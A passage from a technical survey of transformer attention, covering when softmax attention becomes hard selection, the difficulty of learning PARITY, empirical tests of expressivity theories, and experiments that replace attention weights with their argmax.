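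Later work has relaxed some of these assumptions. *Attention with Trained Embeddings Provably Selects Important Tokens* (2025) adds trainable embeddings and notes that earlier papers mostly trained the attention weights of a single layer. *Gaussian Match-and-Copy* (2026) proves a max-margin result for squared loss in a minimal model of an induction head, again under technical assumptions. In that model, the query-key norm grows logarithmically with training time.

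### How long hardening takes

Logarithmic growth is very slow. Suppose a head has two positions with values 1 and 0, and gradient descent adjusts the score gap g to maximize the output. The output is the weight w on the first position, so g grows at the rate w(1 − w), which is close to exp(−g) once g is large. The gradient therefore shrinks towards zero as the head sharpens. Starting from a gap of zero, it takes 158 units of training time to reach a gap of 5 and about 22,000 to reach 10. Reaching a gap of 104, where the second position's weight becomes exactly zero in 32-bit arithmetic, would take about 10⁴⁵ units.

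Growth is even slower with squared loss. In *Gaussian Match-and-Copy*, its leading term is half the logarithm of the number of training steps. If we scale the max-margin solution to have a score gap of 1, the gap after a million steps is about 6.9. With 999 competitors at that gap, the highest-scoring position would get only about half the attention weight.

Other optimisers can reach hard selection faster. Tarzanagh and colleagues found that dividing each gradient by its length made the head select a single token much sooner, because the updates no longer shrank. AdamW also rescales its updates, so the times above are not estimates for language models trained with it. But "asymptotically hard" describes the limit of unlimited training, and a finished model may be far from that limit.

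### Training the values as well

In a real transformer, training changes the values along with the scores. *Gradient Flow Polarizes Softmax Outputs towards Low-Entropy Solutions* (Varre, Rofin and Flammarion, 2026) shows that training both can produce selection even when the task doesn't need it. The paper's model multiplies trainable values by a softmax over trainable scores, and logistic loss rewards a large output in a fixed direction. Evenly spread attention could produce such an output if all the values grew.

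Suppose two positions start with equal weights and values of 1.1 and 1.0. Shifting weight to the first position raises the output, so training raises that position's score. Each value grows in proportion to its weight, so the first value then grows faster, and training shifts still more weight to it. Varre and colleagues prove that this feedback continues until all the weight is on the position whose value had the largest initial lead.

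Their guarantee on the speed is weak. For p positions whose initial values differ by at least δ, the ratio of any other weight to the winner's is at most

1 / (1 + (δ/p)·G)

where G grows like the logarithm of training time. With ten positions, δ = 0.1 and G equal to ln t, the bound after a million units of time still allows the runner-up 88 per cent of the winner's weight. The true ratio may fall much faster. Under squared loss G stays finite, so the weights only become partly concentrated.

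Varre and colleagues also compared 7-billion-parameter language models that differed in whether they used softmax or unnormalised sigmoid attention. The softmax heads put a larger share of their total weight on the top token, but some of that concentration may be of little use for retrieval. In small models trained on an induction task, heads often became attention sinks, putting over 90 per cent of their weight on the first token at positions where there was nothing to retrieve. The argmax would correctly identify that token, but it would be wrong to conclude that the head was looking up the token's content.

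### When the task needs an average

Max-margin selection assumes that one token is strictly best. If a head has fixed values of 1 and 0 and the target is 0.5, the best score gap is zero, and training shrinks a gap in either direction. Training similarly favors uniform attention in a head that supplies the fraction of 1s for MAJORITY. If that head's scores are all zero, multiplying them by a larger constant leaves its attention uniform.

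A task must require averaging, not just permit it, to keep attention spread across many tokens. Varre and colleagues trained classifiers on sequences in which every token revealed the correct label, so any distribution of attention could give the right answer. With one layer and one head, changing a single token could often flip the prediction, as expected if the head had concentrated on a few tokens. The effect faded as they added heads and layers, because different heads concentrated on different tokens.

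### Weight decay and query-key normalisation

Most large models train with weight decay, which shrinks every weight slightly at each step. If we add a pull of λg towards zero to the earlier two-position example, the gap g stops growing when w(1 − w) = λg. With λ = 0.01, the gap settles at about 3.3. Making the decay a hundred times weaker, with λ = 0.0001, raises it only to about 7.2.

Merrill and colleagues tested weight decay by training small language models for one epoch with AdamW. They report that the parameter norm stopped growing at a decay value between 0.001 and 0.01, yet also conclude that growth is likely at the common setting of 0.01. These two claims are hard to reconcile, and one epoch is a short training run.

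More recent evidence suggests that norms depend heavily on the training schedule. In a 1.2-billion-parameter model, *Fantastic Pretraining Optimizers and Where to Find Them II* (2026) found that weight norms rose and fell with the learning rate, shrinking towards the end of training. Without weight decay, they kept growing. *Weight Decay and Neuron Condensation* (2026) found that weight decay shrank the query and key matrices in a small transformer, though at an unusually strong 0.8.

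In theory, too, weight decay rules out unlimited growth. According to *Uniform Scaling Limits in AdamW-Trained Transformers* (2026), if AdamW with weight decay converges, it converges to a solution of an optimization problem that limits the size of each parameter. But a finite limit can still allow very sharp attention. At a decay of 0.1, a weight would have to reach about 10 before the decay balanced AdamW's roughly unit-sized updates, and matrices with entries that large could produce enormous attention scores.

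Query-key normalisation breaks the connection between matrix norms and scores more directly. It rescales every query and key to a standard length before taking their dot product, so doubling the query matrix leaves the scores unchanged. *The Gradient Difference Induced by Detaching the Denominator in QK Normalization* (2026) explains that the matrix norm then affects how far the matrix rotates at each training step, and that under AdamW, weight decay and growth in the norm can balance at an equilibrium.

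Suppose queries and keys have 64 entries and a fixed length of 8. After the usual division by 8, a perfectly aligned key scores 8 and an unrelated, perpendicular key scores 0. The aligned key gets 75 per cent of the weight when there are 999 unrelated keys, but only 0.3 per cent when there are a million. Many implementations include a learned multiplier that can raise this ceiling, so the growth of that multiplier matters, rather than the growth of the query and key matrices.

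### Measurements during training

Researchers often track sharpness with the entropy of the attention weights, −(w₁ ln w₁ + … + wₙ ln wₙ). The entropy is 0 when one position has all the weight and ln n when attention is uniform.

Attention entropy can fall as a model learns. *Emergent Capabilities Arise Randomly from Learning Sparse Attention Patterns* (2026) reports that, in a single-layer transformer trained on a linear map, the entropy of two of the eight heads dropped just as the loss for one row of the map fell to zero. Both heads had learned attention patterns for that row. When the experimenters biased the scores towards the correct pattern, a model that had made almost no progress in 10,000 steps converged in under 1,000, so the difficulty of finding the right positions was evidently what had held up training.

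However, *Training Dynamics of Transformers on Unbounded Inputs* (2026) finds that the sharpening of attention can lag behind learning in the output layer. The paper tracks the difference between the attention weight on the relevant position and the largest weight elsewhere.

For language models, *When Does Sparsity Mitigate the Curse of Depth in LLMs* (2026) found that training on longer sequences led to lower attention entropy at every evaluation length tested. This is consistent with training compensating for dilution, though other explanations are possible. Sharpening isn't always beneficial. *Learning Less Is More* (2026) argues that upper layers can harm pretraining by specialising too early, and finds that gated feed-forward layers keep the upper layers' early attention scores smaller and their entropy higher.

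These results show that training can sharpen attention, but entropy doesn't measure the score gap. A head with 90 per cent of its weight on one position and the rest spread evenly over 999 others has an entropy of 1.02, close to the 1.10 of a head that divides its weight equally among three positions. Argmax may be a suitable description of the first head, but it would be badly wrong for the second.

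### Sensitivity and the difficulty of learning PARITY

Yang and colleagues took the difficulty of learning PARITY as evidence for unique-hard attention, which can't express PARITY. Hahn and Rofin (2024), in *Why are Sensitive Functions Hard for Transformers?*, offer an explanation that doesn't assume hard attention. In their account, soft-attention solutions exist but occupy tiny, isolated regions of parameter space.

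Their theory uses average sensitivity, which is the average number of bits in a random string whose individual flipping would change the answer. For PARITY, this is always the full length n. For MAJORITY, it grows only in proportion to √n and is about 25 for strings of 1,001 bits. For a function that returns the first bit, it is 1.

Softmax spreads out the influence of each bit, so a transformer computing PARITY has to amplify small differences, through large weights or through layer normalisation. Hahn and Rofin prove that

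C × (average squared amplification) ≥ s/√(n ln n) − H/n

where s is the average sensitivity, H is the number of heads per layer and C depends on the size of the parameters. For PARITY the main term on the right is about 4.7 at 100 bits and 33 at 10,000. For MAJORITY it stays below 1.

Amplification makes the solution sensitive to small changes in the weights. Suppose layer normalisation has to magnify a difference of 1/n to about 1, and a slight change in the weights adds an unrelated difference of 0.001. At n = 100, the signal is ten times larger than this error. At n = 100,000, the signal is a hundred times smaller than the error, so layer normalisation mostly magnifies the error.

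Hahn and Rofin's main theorem generalizes this. If the outputs are 1 and −1, a tiny random change to the parameters changes the output on sufficiently long inputs by an expected squared amount of at least about s/n. This bound is 1 for PARITY, the same error as a network that always outputs 0, and tends to zero for MAJORITY as n grows. PARITY solutions therefore lie in sharp minima of the loss, where a small step in almost any direction causes large errors. Scaling the first layer's scores by ln n, which offsets dilution, doesn't remove the problem.

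Experiments on transformers trained with inputs of 4 to 30 bits measured sharpness, or how much small parameter changes affected the converged models. Sharpness rose steadily with input length for PARITY. For MAJORITY and the tasks of outputting the first bit or the mean, it was orders of magnitude lower and hardly increased with length. During training on 25-bit PARITY, sharpness jumped just as the loss fell to zero. Weight decay then reduced the parameter norm while the amplification from layer normalisation increased, so even a successful solution didn't require ever-growing weights.

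The theorem covers only very long inputs and transformers without a causal mask, and it describes the loss landscape rather than the path that training takes through it. Still, it is consistent with Altabaa and colleagues' finding that transformers can fail to fit even their PARITY training data, which suggests an optimisation problem. It also explains why writing intermediate steps helps, since each step then depends on only two symbols. Hahn and Rofin found that with these steps, sharpness stayed low even at lengths of around 300.

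## Tests of the theories' predictions on small trained transformers

A theory about what transformers can express predicts how trained ones behave only if training finds the solutions that exist. Altabaa and colleagues tested how far this assumption holds by comparing the predictions of seven theories with the performance of trained models on one set of tasks. Some of the theories assume hard attention and one assumes uniform attention, so the results are evidence about which idealisation is closer to real models.

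### Seven theories and their predictions

Five of the theories are familiar by now. Under the first three, a task is easy if it is star-free, in AC0 or in TC0. Under the fourth, it is easy if a single C-RASP program solves it at every length. Under the sensitivity theory, it is hard if its average sensitivity grows in proportion to the input length. The remaining two treat attention as communication:

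- Massively parallel computation (MPC) treats each position as a machine with limited memory. In each round, a machine can carry out any computation on its own data and then exchange a limited amount of data with the others. A task is easy if a fixed number of rounds is enough at every length.
- The bounded attention prefix oracle (BAPO) cuts the input in two at any point. Only a summary of fixed size and a fixed number of selected tokens can pass from the first part to the second. PARITY is easy, because one bit is enough. MAJORITY is hard, because the second part needs a count.

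Altabaa and colleagues grouped their tasks into 19 rows. The tasks include MAJORITY, PARITY, Dyck languages, k-hop induction and INDEX, where the model returns the symbol at a given position. In variants of INDEX, the model looks up two or three bits and combines them. Other tasks depend on two or three hidden positions that the model has to discover, and others involve binary addition or graphs. Where a prediction was missing, the researchers proved one themselves.

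### How they trained and graded the models

In the first experiment, every model had four layers, four heads per layer, vectors of 256 numbers and rotary position embeddings. Each model was trained and tested on inputs of a single size, between 8 and 256. The training sets held between 256 and 65,536 examples, with five random seeds for each combination. A task counted as easy if any run passed at size 256.

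The second experiment tested length generalisation. Altabaa and colleagues trained models on inputs of sizes 8 to 32 and tested them on sizes up to 256. They used 27 configurations, combining three model sizes with nine ways of encoding position, again with five seeds each. A task counted as easy if at least one trained model passed at every size.

To pass, a model needed a score of at least 90 per cent. The score is (a − b)/(1 − b), where a is the model's accuracy and b is the accuracy of the best constant answer. This version of MAJORITY counts a tie as 1, so always answering 1 is right 52.5 per cent of the time on 256-bit inputs, and a model needs 95.2 per cent accuracy to pass. A model that misjudged only the ties would score 89.5 per cent and just fail, so passing requires judging some ties correctly.

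These are the results that bear most directly on attention, with the predictions of the star-free theory (unique-hard attention) and of C-RASP (uniform attention):

| Task | Star-free | C-RASP | Same size | Longer inputs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MAJORITY | Hard | Easy | Easy | Easy |
| PARITY | Hard | Hard | Hard | Hard |
| INDEX | Hard | Hard | Easy | – |
| Dyck-1, bounded depth | Easy | Easy | Easy | Hard |
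| Dyck-1, unbounded depth | Hard | Easy | Hard | Easy |
| 1-hop induction | Easy | Hard | Easy | Easy |
| 2-hop induction | Easy | Hard | Hard | Hard |
| 3-hop induction | Easy | Hard | Hard | Hard |

(The length-generalisation version of INDEX only asked about the first 20 positions, which makes it a different task.)

### Counting

The transformers learned MAJORITY and still solved it on inputs eight times longer than any in training, although all three theories that assume hard attention had predicted that it would be difficult.

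Success at a single input length wouldn't be strong evidence against hard attention. With four heads, a position can add four other positions' totals to its own in each layer, so after four layers it can hold the sum of 5⁴ = 625 bits. A unique-hard transformer of this size could therefore compute MAJORITY on 256 bits. But it would need heads that attend to particular distant positions, which it couldn't learn from strings of at most 32 bits. A uniform head follows the same rule at every length, so the result on longer inputs is stronger evidence.

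In the first experiment, the models solved Dyck-1 with unbounded depth only up to size 64. In the second, a model trained on sizes up to 32 solved it at size 256. Position encoding probably explains the difference. All the models in the first experiment used rotary embeddings, while the successful model in the second had no position encoding apart from a starting token. This setup is close to that of the C-RASP program that counts brackets. However, this was the only one of the 27 configurations that worked, and only one of its five seeds succeeded.

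### Induction

For one-hop induction, the positions are reversed. Hard attention can select the latest match, but C-RASP can't express the task. Altabaa and colleagues prove this from the known result that no C-RASP program recognises the language of strings over a, b and e that contain two b's with only e's between them. If we rewrite a as qa, b as qb and e as ee, the string beb becomes qbeeqb. At the second q, the hop finds the previous q and returns the symbol after it, which is b. A hop from any later q likewise returns the last a or b before it, so a C-RASP program for one hop could be used to recognise the language, which is impossible.

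The trained models nevertheless solved the one-hop task, and 5 of the 27 configurations generalised to length 256. These five used relative position encodings, which depend on the distance between two positions.

The models hardly ever had to retrieve anything from far back in the string. Each symbol was drawn at random from the three that differ from its predecessor, so the previous occurrence of the current symbol is four positions back on average, whatever the length of the string, and more than 32 positions back only about 3.5 times in a million. But a string of 256 symbols contains about 60 earlier occurrences of the current symbol, so the models had to ignore a growing number of older matches as strings got longer.

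The models solved two hops only at size 8 and never solved three. Distance doesn't explain these failures either, since each hop moves back only three places on average. Sanford and colleagues' construction needs three layers for either task, and these models had four. A solution therefore exists, as hard-attention theory predicts, but training didn't find it.

### PARITY

The models failed to learn PARITY even at size 8, where there are only 256 possible strings. Training made eight passes through 65,536 examples, so each string appeared about 2,000 times. Accuracy on examples from the training set was still only between 49.7 and 59.1 per cent, depending on the seed.

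Several theories correctly predict that PARITY is hard, but the limits of hard attention can't explain the difficulty on eight-bit inputs. Two layers of four unique-hard heads can gather all eight bits, and a feed-forward layer can store the answers. Altabaa and colleagues think the sensitivity theory comes closest to the real cause, which is a difficulty in optimisation. The training recipe may also matter. Every run had 2,048 steps at a constant learning rate, whereas Hahn and Rofin trained transformers successfully on 25-bit PARITY.

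### How much width uniform attention needs

Using only uniform attention, C-RASP can express everything that fixed-precision soft attention computes without position encodings. But Yang and Chiang's simulation needs a separate set of counts for every possible query, and Altabaa and colleagues prove that this exponential increase is sometimes unavoidable.

Their example is a lookup task. A key is a list of m signs, each +1 or −1. The input contains all L = 2ᵐ keys, each with a value of +1 or −1, followed by one key as the query. The model has to return that key's value.

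A uniform head averages over the list in the same way whatever the query is, so its averages must preserve enough information to answer every possible query. There are 2ᴸ ways to assign the values. A C-RASP count takes at most L + 1 different values, so s counts can distinguish all the assignments only if

(L + 1)ˢ ≥ 2ᴸ, or s ≥ L / log₂(L + 1)

This means at least 11 counts for m = 6 and more than 52,000 for m = 20. By a similar argument, a uniform-attention transformer with D layers and p-bit numbers needs a width of at least 2ᵐ/(D(p + m)).

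One softmax head can do the task with vectors of only m + 2 numbers. It multiplies the dot product of query and key by ½ ln(3m), so a key that differs from the query in t signs scores t·ln(3m) below the match. For m = 6 the weights are:

| Position | Weight | Value |
|---|---|---|
| Matching key | 0.42 | the answer |
| The query itself | 0.42 | 0 |
| The other 63 keys together | 0.16 | +1 or −1 |

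Even if all the other keys have the opposite value, the output is at least 0.42 − 0.16 = 0.26 in the right direction, so its sign gives the answer. The head is selective, but its attention is far from hard. It puts less than half its weight on the position it looks up, and that position only ties for the top score. Replacing softmax with an argmax that breaks ties to the right would select the query itself, whose value is 0.

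A small score gap is also enough for the head, because most of the keys differ from the query in many signs. With m = 20 there are about a million keys, but the gap is only ln 60, or about 4.1. If every competing key scored just 4.1 below the match, dilution would leave the match with almost no attention weight.

Altabaa and colleagues then trained both kinds of model for m from 2 to 6. The softmax models reached 100 per cent accuracy with every seed, even with one layer, one head and the minimal width. The uniform models did well at m = 2 but fell to about 55 per cent at m = 6, where guessing gives 50 per cent.

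This agrees with the theorem, but the theorem doesn't explain it. With 16-bit numbers, four layers and m = 6, the minimum width is 64/(4 × 22), which is less than 1. The larger uniform model had a width of 256, and a simple program with 64 counts solves the task. The model could apparently have represented a solution that training didn't find, and Altabaa and colleagues accept that difficulty in learning may have contributed.

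### What the scores mean

Here is how often each theory's predictions matched the results:

| Theory | Attention assumed | Same size (of 19) | Longer inputs (of 16) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Star-free | Unique-hard | 15 | 10 |
| AC0 | Unique-hard | 12 | 8 |
| TC0 | Soft | 10 | 8 |
| C-RASP | Uniform | 16 | 13 |
| MPC | Exchange of messages | 10 | 8 |
| BAPO | Hard | 12 | 8 |
| Sensitivity | Soft | 6 (of 9) | 5 (of 6) |
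| "Every task is hard" | – | 11 | 10 |

The last row is a baseline rather than a theory. Most of the tasks were hard, so a restrictive theory gets many of them right whatever it assumes about attention. TC0 and MPC both do worse than the baseline at a single size because they classify 17 of the 19 tasks as easy. The star-free theory beats the baseline at a single size but only equals it on longer inputs.

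The two best theories make opposite assumptions about attention, but they make the same prediction on 14 of the 19 tasks, and 13 of those predictions are correct at a single size. On the other five, the star-free theory is right about one-hop induction and unbounded Dyck-1, and C-RASP is right about MAJORITY and about induction with two and three hops. C-RASP's lead of 16 to 15 is very weak evidence about whether attention is closer to uniform or to hard.

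Two of C-RASP's three wins also have a doubtful basis. It classifies two and three hops as hard because it can't express even a single hop, but the models learned a single hop. What they failed to learn was how to chain hops together, and C-RASP gives no account of that. (Strictly, the impossibility proof for k hops also needs an alphabet of at least k + 3 symbols. The experiments used four, so it covers only one hop.)

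Both theories also correctly predicted that the models would fail to determine whether a given edge appears in a list of a graph's edges. The models failed when they received feedback only on the final answer. Altabaa and colleagues then put the query before the list and gave feedback after every edge. With these changes, the models solved the task at every size except 128, where the best run scored 87 per cent. The original failure supports both theories, although a different training signal largely removed it.

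These experiments measure the accuracy of whole models, so they don't show what a particular head does. For Dyck-1 with bounded depth, the star-free theory predicts success because hard attention can evaluate the necessary logical formulas, and C-RASP predicts success because a program can count brackets. The models did succeed at a single size, but their accuracy doesn't show whether their heads were selecting or averaging. The results are also based on the best run, so the other runs may have found different solutions or none.

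Altabaa and colleagues also gave the tasks to five pretrained language models, including GPT-5 and DeepSeek-V3.2, with reasoning switched off. At size 128, these models passed only the tests for whether a single item is present or absent. They failed MAJORITY, which much smaller transformers had learned. Predicting that every task is hard would match 15 of those 17 results, while C-RASP's predictions match 12. Success or failure in these tests depends on much more than the form of attention.

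### Sporadic errors in the flip-flop task

A pass mark of 90 per cent can also hide rare errors. In *Exposing Attention Glitches with Flip-Flop Language Modeling*, Liu, Ash and colleagues (2023) treated any accuracy below 100 per cent as a failure.

Strings in the flip-flop language alternate between instructions and bits, as in "w 0 i 1 i 0 r 0", where w, i and r stand for write, ignore and read. The bit after a read instruction must match the most recently written bit. A two-layer transformer can predict this bit. The first layer marks each bit with its instruction, and the second finds the latest written bit.

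They trained transformers on strings of 512 tokens in which 80 per cent of the instructions were "ignore", and then changed the proportions:

| Strings | Writes | Ignores | Typical distance to the latest write |
|---|---|---|---|
| Training | 10% | 80% | 10 instructions |
| Sparse test | 1% | 98% | 70 instructions |
| Dense test | 45% | 10% | 2 instructions |

The transformers could appear perfect on new strings of the kind they were trained on, but they made scattered errors on the other two kinds. The error rate varied between seeds and even between checkpoints of the same training run. A one-layer LSTM trained on a twentieth as much data made no errors in any of 100 runs. Because the bits are random, a head that retrieves the wrong bit still gives the right answer half the time, so wrong retrievals may be about twice as common as errors.

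Dilution is one possible cause, but Liu and colleagues point to another that would also affect hard attention. They show that a one-layer model with a linear position encoding can concentrate its attention on the wrong position unless its weights satisfy an exact condition.

For example, suppose a head adds a bonus to each score that grows steadily towards the end of the string. In a dense string, two writes may be only two tokens apart. To give the later one ten times the weight of the earlier one, the bonus must rise by ln 10 over two tokens, or about 1.15 per token. But the bonus also favours recent ignored bits. If the latest write is 20 tokens back, its score before the bonus must be about 23 higher than an ignored bit's for it to be selected. If it is 140 tokens back, as in a typical sparse string, the difference must be about 161. A head that scores writes 50 higher than ignored bits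 would work on most training strings but select an ignored bit on the sparse ones. It would put nearly all of its weight on that bit, so a sharper softmax wouldn't help.

Liu and colleagues tried to reduce the errors with standard regularisation and with training penalties that encourage sharper attention. The sharpening penalties cut the errors by about a factor of ten, but nothing they tried removed them all. We would expect this if some errors came from diffuse attention and others from sharp attention to the wrong place, though the experiment doesn't separate the two causes.

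### Finding the largest item in a longer list

Veličković, Perivolaropoulos and colleagues (2024) examined attention weights directly in *Softmax is not Enough (for Sharp Size Generalisation)*. They trained a model with a single attention head to find the largest item in a set and report one of that item's features. On sets of at most 16 items, the sizes used in training, the head concentrated its weight on the largest item. As they repeatedly doubled the set size, the weights spread out and eventually approached uniform attention.

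Ordinary dilution explains some of this, but in this task the largest items also get closer together as the set grows. If the values are random numbers between 0 and 1, the two largest differ on average by 1/17 in a set of 16 and by 1/1,025 in a set of 1,024. If scores rise in proportion to values, the gap between the top two scores shrinks by a factor of about 60.

Veličković and colleagues also measured the spread between the highest and lowest scores in two of Google's language models while they processed about 4,000 tokens of code. The average spread per head was 5.7 in Gemma 2B and 5.8 in Gemma 7B. At a position that sees 4,000 tokens, a spread of 5.7 limits the top weight to

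1 / (1 + 3,999·exp(−5.7)) ≈ 0.07

An argmax reading of such a head would ignore at least 93 per cent of its attention weight. But the widest spreads were 14.8 and 32.7, and a head with either spread could put more than 99 per cent of its weight on one token. The argmax can therefore be a much fairer summary of some heads than of others in the same model.

Setting the temperature to zero would make every head put all its weight on the highest-scoring item again, but Veličković and colleagues warn that on larger inputs this may be the wrong item. They propose an adaptive temperature, which sharpens the weights at inference time while keeping some weight on the other items, and they call it an ad hoc remedy.

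### Changing the temperature

According to Yang and colleagues, Chiang and Cholak (2022) and Nakanishi (2025) both found that making the temperature proportional to 1/ln n can improve length generalisation. This scaling offsets dilution when the score gap is constant.

If a head trained on 32 positions scores one position 5 above the others, which all have equal scores, it gives the top position 83 per cent of its weight. At 256 positions, this falls to 37 per cent. Logarithmic scaling multiplies the scores by ln 256 / ln 32 = 1.6, which raises the gap to 8 and the top weight to 92 per cent. The same scaling would do little for the head that attends to the largest item, because its gap shrinks much faster than the logarithm grows. It also would not correct a flip-flop head that ranks the wrong position first.

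A lower temperature can help even if it doesn't depend on length. Ram, Xia and Soatto (2025), in *Learning to Focus*, trained language models with between 400 million and 9.5 billion parameters and multiplied the usual temperature by a constant. Of the constants they tried, from 0.3 to 0.6, the best was 0.4, which multiplies every score by 2.5. They also tried a version in which each layer computes its own temperature from its input. For a model with 2.7 billion parameters, the average accuracy on seven language benchmarks was:

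| Attention temperature | Average accuracy (%) |
|---|---|
| Standard | 55.8 |
| Fixed at 0.4 times the standard | 58.0 |
| Learned | 56.7 |

The fixed temperature also improved most results on long inputs, with the largest gains in retrieval and in learning from examples in the prompt. The learned temperature needed a minimum, which worked best at 5, compared with a standard temperature of 11.3. Smaller minimums could make the model much worse. Ram and colleagues suggest that very sharp attention restricts the features a layer can pick out.

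The constant temperature factor may have helped by removing a limit that training couldn't easily get round. Training could normally get the same effect by enlarging the query weights, but these models use query-key normalisation, which cancels such growth. The experiments don't settle whether this is why the temperature helped, because every model had the normalisation.

Multiplying attention scores by a constant can only postpone dilution. If the gap between the top score and the others rose from 5 to 12.5 and nothing else changed, the top position would keep at least two thirds of the attention weight with up to about 134,000 equally scored competitors, instead of 74. In practice, a model trained at a lower temperature will also learn different scores.

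### Selecting by position or by content

Accuracy on longer inputs also depends on how a head finds its target. *Positional versus Symbolic Attention Heads* compares two tasks with the same structure in 12-layer transformers with one head per layer. In the number task, each number gives the distance to the next step. For the sequence "n k 2 1", the model starts at the 1, goes back one place to the 2, then goes back two places and returns n. In the letter task, the sequence consists of pairs, and the second symbol of each pair identifies the first symbol of the pair to visit next. Both tasks take one to four steps.

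Each head received a positional score and a symbolic score, based on how its attention changed when the input tokens swapped places. A positional head keeps attending to the same positions, while a symbolic head follows the tokens. At the start of training, attention was nearly uniform, so every head scored highly on both. Accuracy reached its maximum only once the heads had become clearly one type or the other. The number task required both types, while the letter task required only symbolic heads.

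The trained models also show that a head can give a token a large weight without copying anything useful from it. In one number-task example, the last token was a 2, and the heads in layers 1 and 2 correctly attended most to the token two places back. But that token hadn't yet received the letter it was meant to pass on, so no information moved. The letter was copied only in layer 3, after it had reached that token. Arrows drawn from the largest weights would have shown the same route in all three layers.

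On longer inputs, the models did much better on the letter task than on the number task, and pretrained language models showed the same difference. This is consistent with how the angles between offsets shrink under rotary embeddings. The shrinking limits positional heads, while symbolic heads can keep comparing the same symbols. Symbolic heads are still subject to dilution, so their advantage is only partial.

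## Experiments that replace learned weights with their argmax

Changing one head in a trained model is a more direct test than measuring the whole model's accuracy. The experimenter lets the model compute its attention scores as usual, replaces the head's softmax with unique-hard attention (also called one-hot attention), and checks whether the model behaves the same way. If the head effectively uses only its highest-scoring position, the model's behavior should not change.

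### The error of an argmax reading

Let t be the top-scoring position of a head with weights w₁, …, wₙ and values v₁, …, vₙ. According to the argmax reading, the head's output is vₜ. The weights add up to 1, so we can write vₜ as w₁vₜ + … + wₙvₜ and subtract it from the real output term by term:

output − vₜ = w₁(v₁ − vₜ) + … + wₙ(vₙ − vₜ)

The term for t itself is zero. Every other position adds its weight times the difference between its value and the top value. Two heads show how little the top weight can reveal about this error:

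| Top weight | Top value | Remaining weight | Output | Error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.6 | 5 | 0.4 on positions with value 5 | 5 | 0 |
| 0.9 | 1 | 0.1 on a position with value −20 | −1.1 | −2.1 |

The first head puts 40 per cent of its weight outside the argmax position, but the argmax reading is exact because all the differences are zero. The second head puts 90 per cent of its weight on a value of 1, but its output is 0.9 × 1 + 0.1 × (−20) = −1.1, so the argmax reading gets the sign wrong. On an attention map, the second head would look better suited to an argmax reading.

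The effect of the error on the model depends on the next computation. Suppose a later layer uses only the sign of the second head's output. The top value is 1 and the other is −20, so the sign is correct only if the residual mass is below 1/21, or about 0.048. If the other value were −1, the sign would be correct for any residual mass below 1/2. The two-thirds rule for values of −1, 0 and 1 is a threshold of the same kind. Other heads and the residual stream also contribute to the later layer's input. If they add 5, the input is 3.9 instead of the 6 expected from the argmax reading, but both are positive. To judge an argmax reading, we therefore need the values and the downstream margin as well as the weights.

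### One-hot attention in models trained on brackets

In *Interpretability Illusions in the Generalization of Simplified Models*, Friedman, Lampinen and colleagues (2024) tested one-hot attention on transformers that had learned a bounded Dyck language with 20 kinds of bracket and a maximum depth of 10. The models had two layers with one head each, 32-dimensional vectors and learned position embeddings. The models were trained on 200,000 sentences, with three random seeds.

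The first head attends broadly, and the model uses its output to compute the nesting depth at each position. The second head uses that depth to find the most recent unclosed bracket. Earlier work had found that transformers trained on Dyck languages develop almost hard attention in their last layer, so Friedman and colleagues replaced only the second head's attention weights with their argmax. A one-hot version of the first head would attend to a single bracket, which isn't enough to determine the depth.

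They used four test sets of 20,000 sentences. A sentence's "structure" is its sequence of opening and closing brackets, ignoring their kinds, so that ([]) and {()} have the same structure. The models had to predict closing brackets at least 10 positions after their partners:

| Test sentences | Original model | With one-hot attention in layer 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Structures seen in training | Perfect | Faithful |
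| New structures, up to 32 tokens | Nearly perfect | Faithful |
| New structures, over 32 tokens | Nearly perfect | Faithful |
| Deeper nesting | About 75% correct | Not faithful, slightly more accurate |

"Faithful" here means that the two models make nearly the same predictions. Models with similar accuracy can still make different predictions. If two models are each right 75 per cent of the time but never err on the same example, they disagree on half of all examples. Friedman and colleagues therefore measured how often the two models' predictions matched, as well as how often each was correct.

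On more deeply nested sentences, the one-hot version did better than the original model. This counts against the argmax reading, because an interpretation should also predict a model's mistakes, and someone using the one-hot version would have overestimated how well the original handles deep nesting.

Friedman and colleagues drew the sentences in this test set from a language with depths of up to 20. In their main description, they say they kept sentences with a maximum depth of at least 10, but in their table of examples, they say the depth must be greater than any in training. If the main description is correct, the set includes sentences of depth exactly 10, a depth the models had already seen in training. The pooled results would then understate the difference at new depths, because the one-hot model's advantage was greatest at the higher depths.

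The advantage was also greatest where the original head already attended most to the correct bracket. Friedman and colleagues conclude that attention to other positions caused these errors. Suppose the correct opening bracket is round and has a weight of 0.4, while three square brackets have 0.2 each. The head's output contains 0.6 of "square" and 0.4 of "round", so a later layer that picks the stronger signal predicts a square bracket. One-hot attention correctly returns "round". The embeddings of depths beyond 10 also lay closer together than those of familiar depths, which may have reduced the score gap, though Friedman and colleagues didn't measure it.

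One-hot attention can't correct an error when the highest-weighted position is wrong. When the original model made mistakes at shallower depths, it often gave the highest weight to a bracket two levels too deep or too shallow.

Two other simplifications mostly failed in the opposite direction. Friedman and colleagues compressed the second head's queries and keys to a few dimensions with singular value decomposition, or replaced each one with the centre of a cluster of similar vectors. With four dimensions, the compressed model matched almost all the original model's predictions on familiar structures but was much less faithful on new ones. With eight, it failed on cases at depths 11 and 12 that the original model got right. Both methods depend on a sample of training data and can discard features that matter only for unusual inputs. One-hot attention doesn't use a data sample, but it discards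 the small weights, which mattered at new depths.

Friedman and colleagues simplified only one component at a time, in models far smaller than any practical language model. They tested only the compression method on four-layer models trained on Java code. When they compressed one head that resembled an induction head, 75 per cent of predictions for repeated words stayed the same in Java, and as few as 61 per cent did in unfamiliar programming languages.

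### Hard attention in translation models and BERT

Experiments with larger models began as attempts to make them faster. In *Learning Hard Retrieval Decoder Attention for Transformers* (Xu, Liu and colleagues, 2020), the task was translation from English into German. The model has an encoder, which reads the English sentence, and a decoder, which writes the German one. Xu and colleagues measured quality in BLEU, a score out of 100 for overlap with human translations:

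| Training | Attention when translating | BLEU |
|---|---|---|
| Soft | Soft | 27.55 |
| Soft | Argmax in the decoder | 26.30 |
| Hard in the decoder | Argmax in the decoder | 27.73 |
| Hard in the decoder | Soft | 27.80 |
| Hard in encoder and decoder | Argmax in both | 26.60 |

(The text of the paper gives the loss in the second row as 1.21, but the scores in its tables differ by 1.25.)

To train with hard attention, Xu and colleagues sampled one position from the softmax weights and calculated gradients as if the head had used the weights. Replacing the trained decoder's weights with their argmax then did not reduce translation quality. So a decoder can translate well when each head reads only one word, but a decoder trained with soft attention uses the other words to some extent. The argmax would therefore describe the heads of the hard-trained decoder more accurately, even though both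 models translate about equally well.

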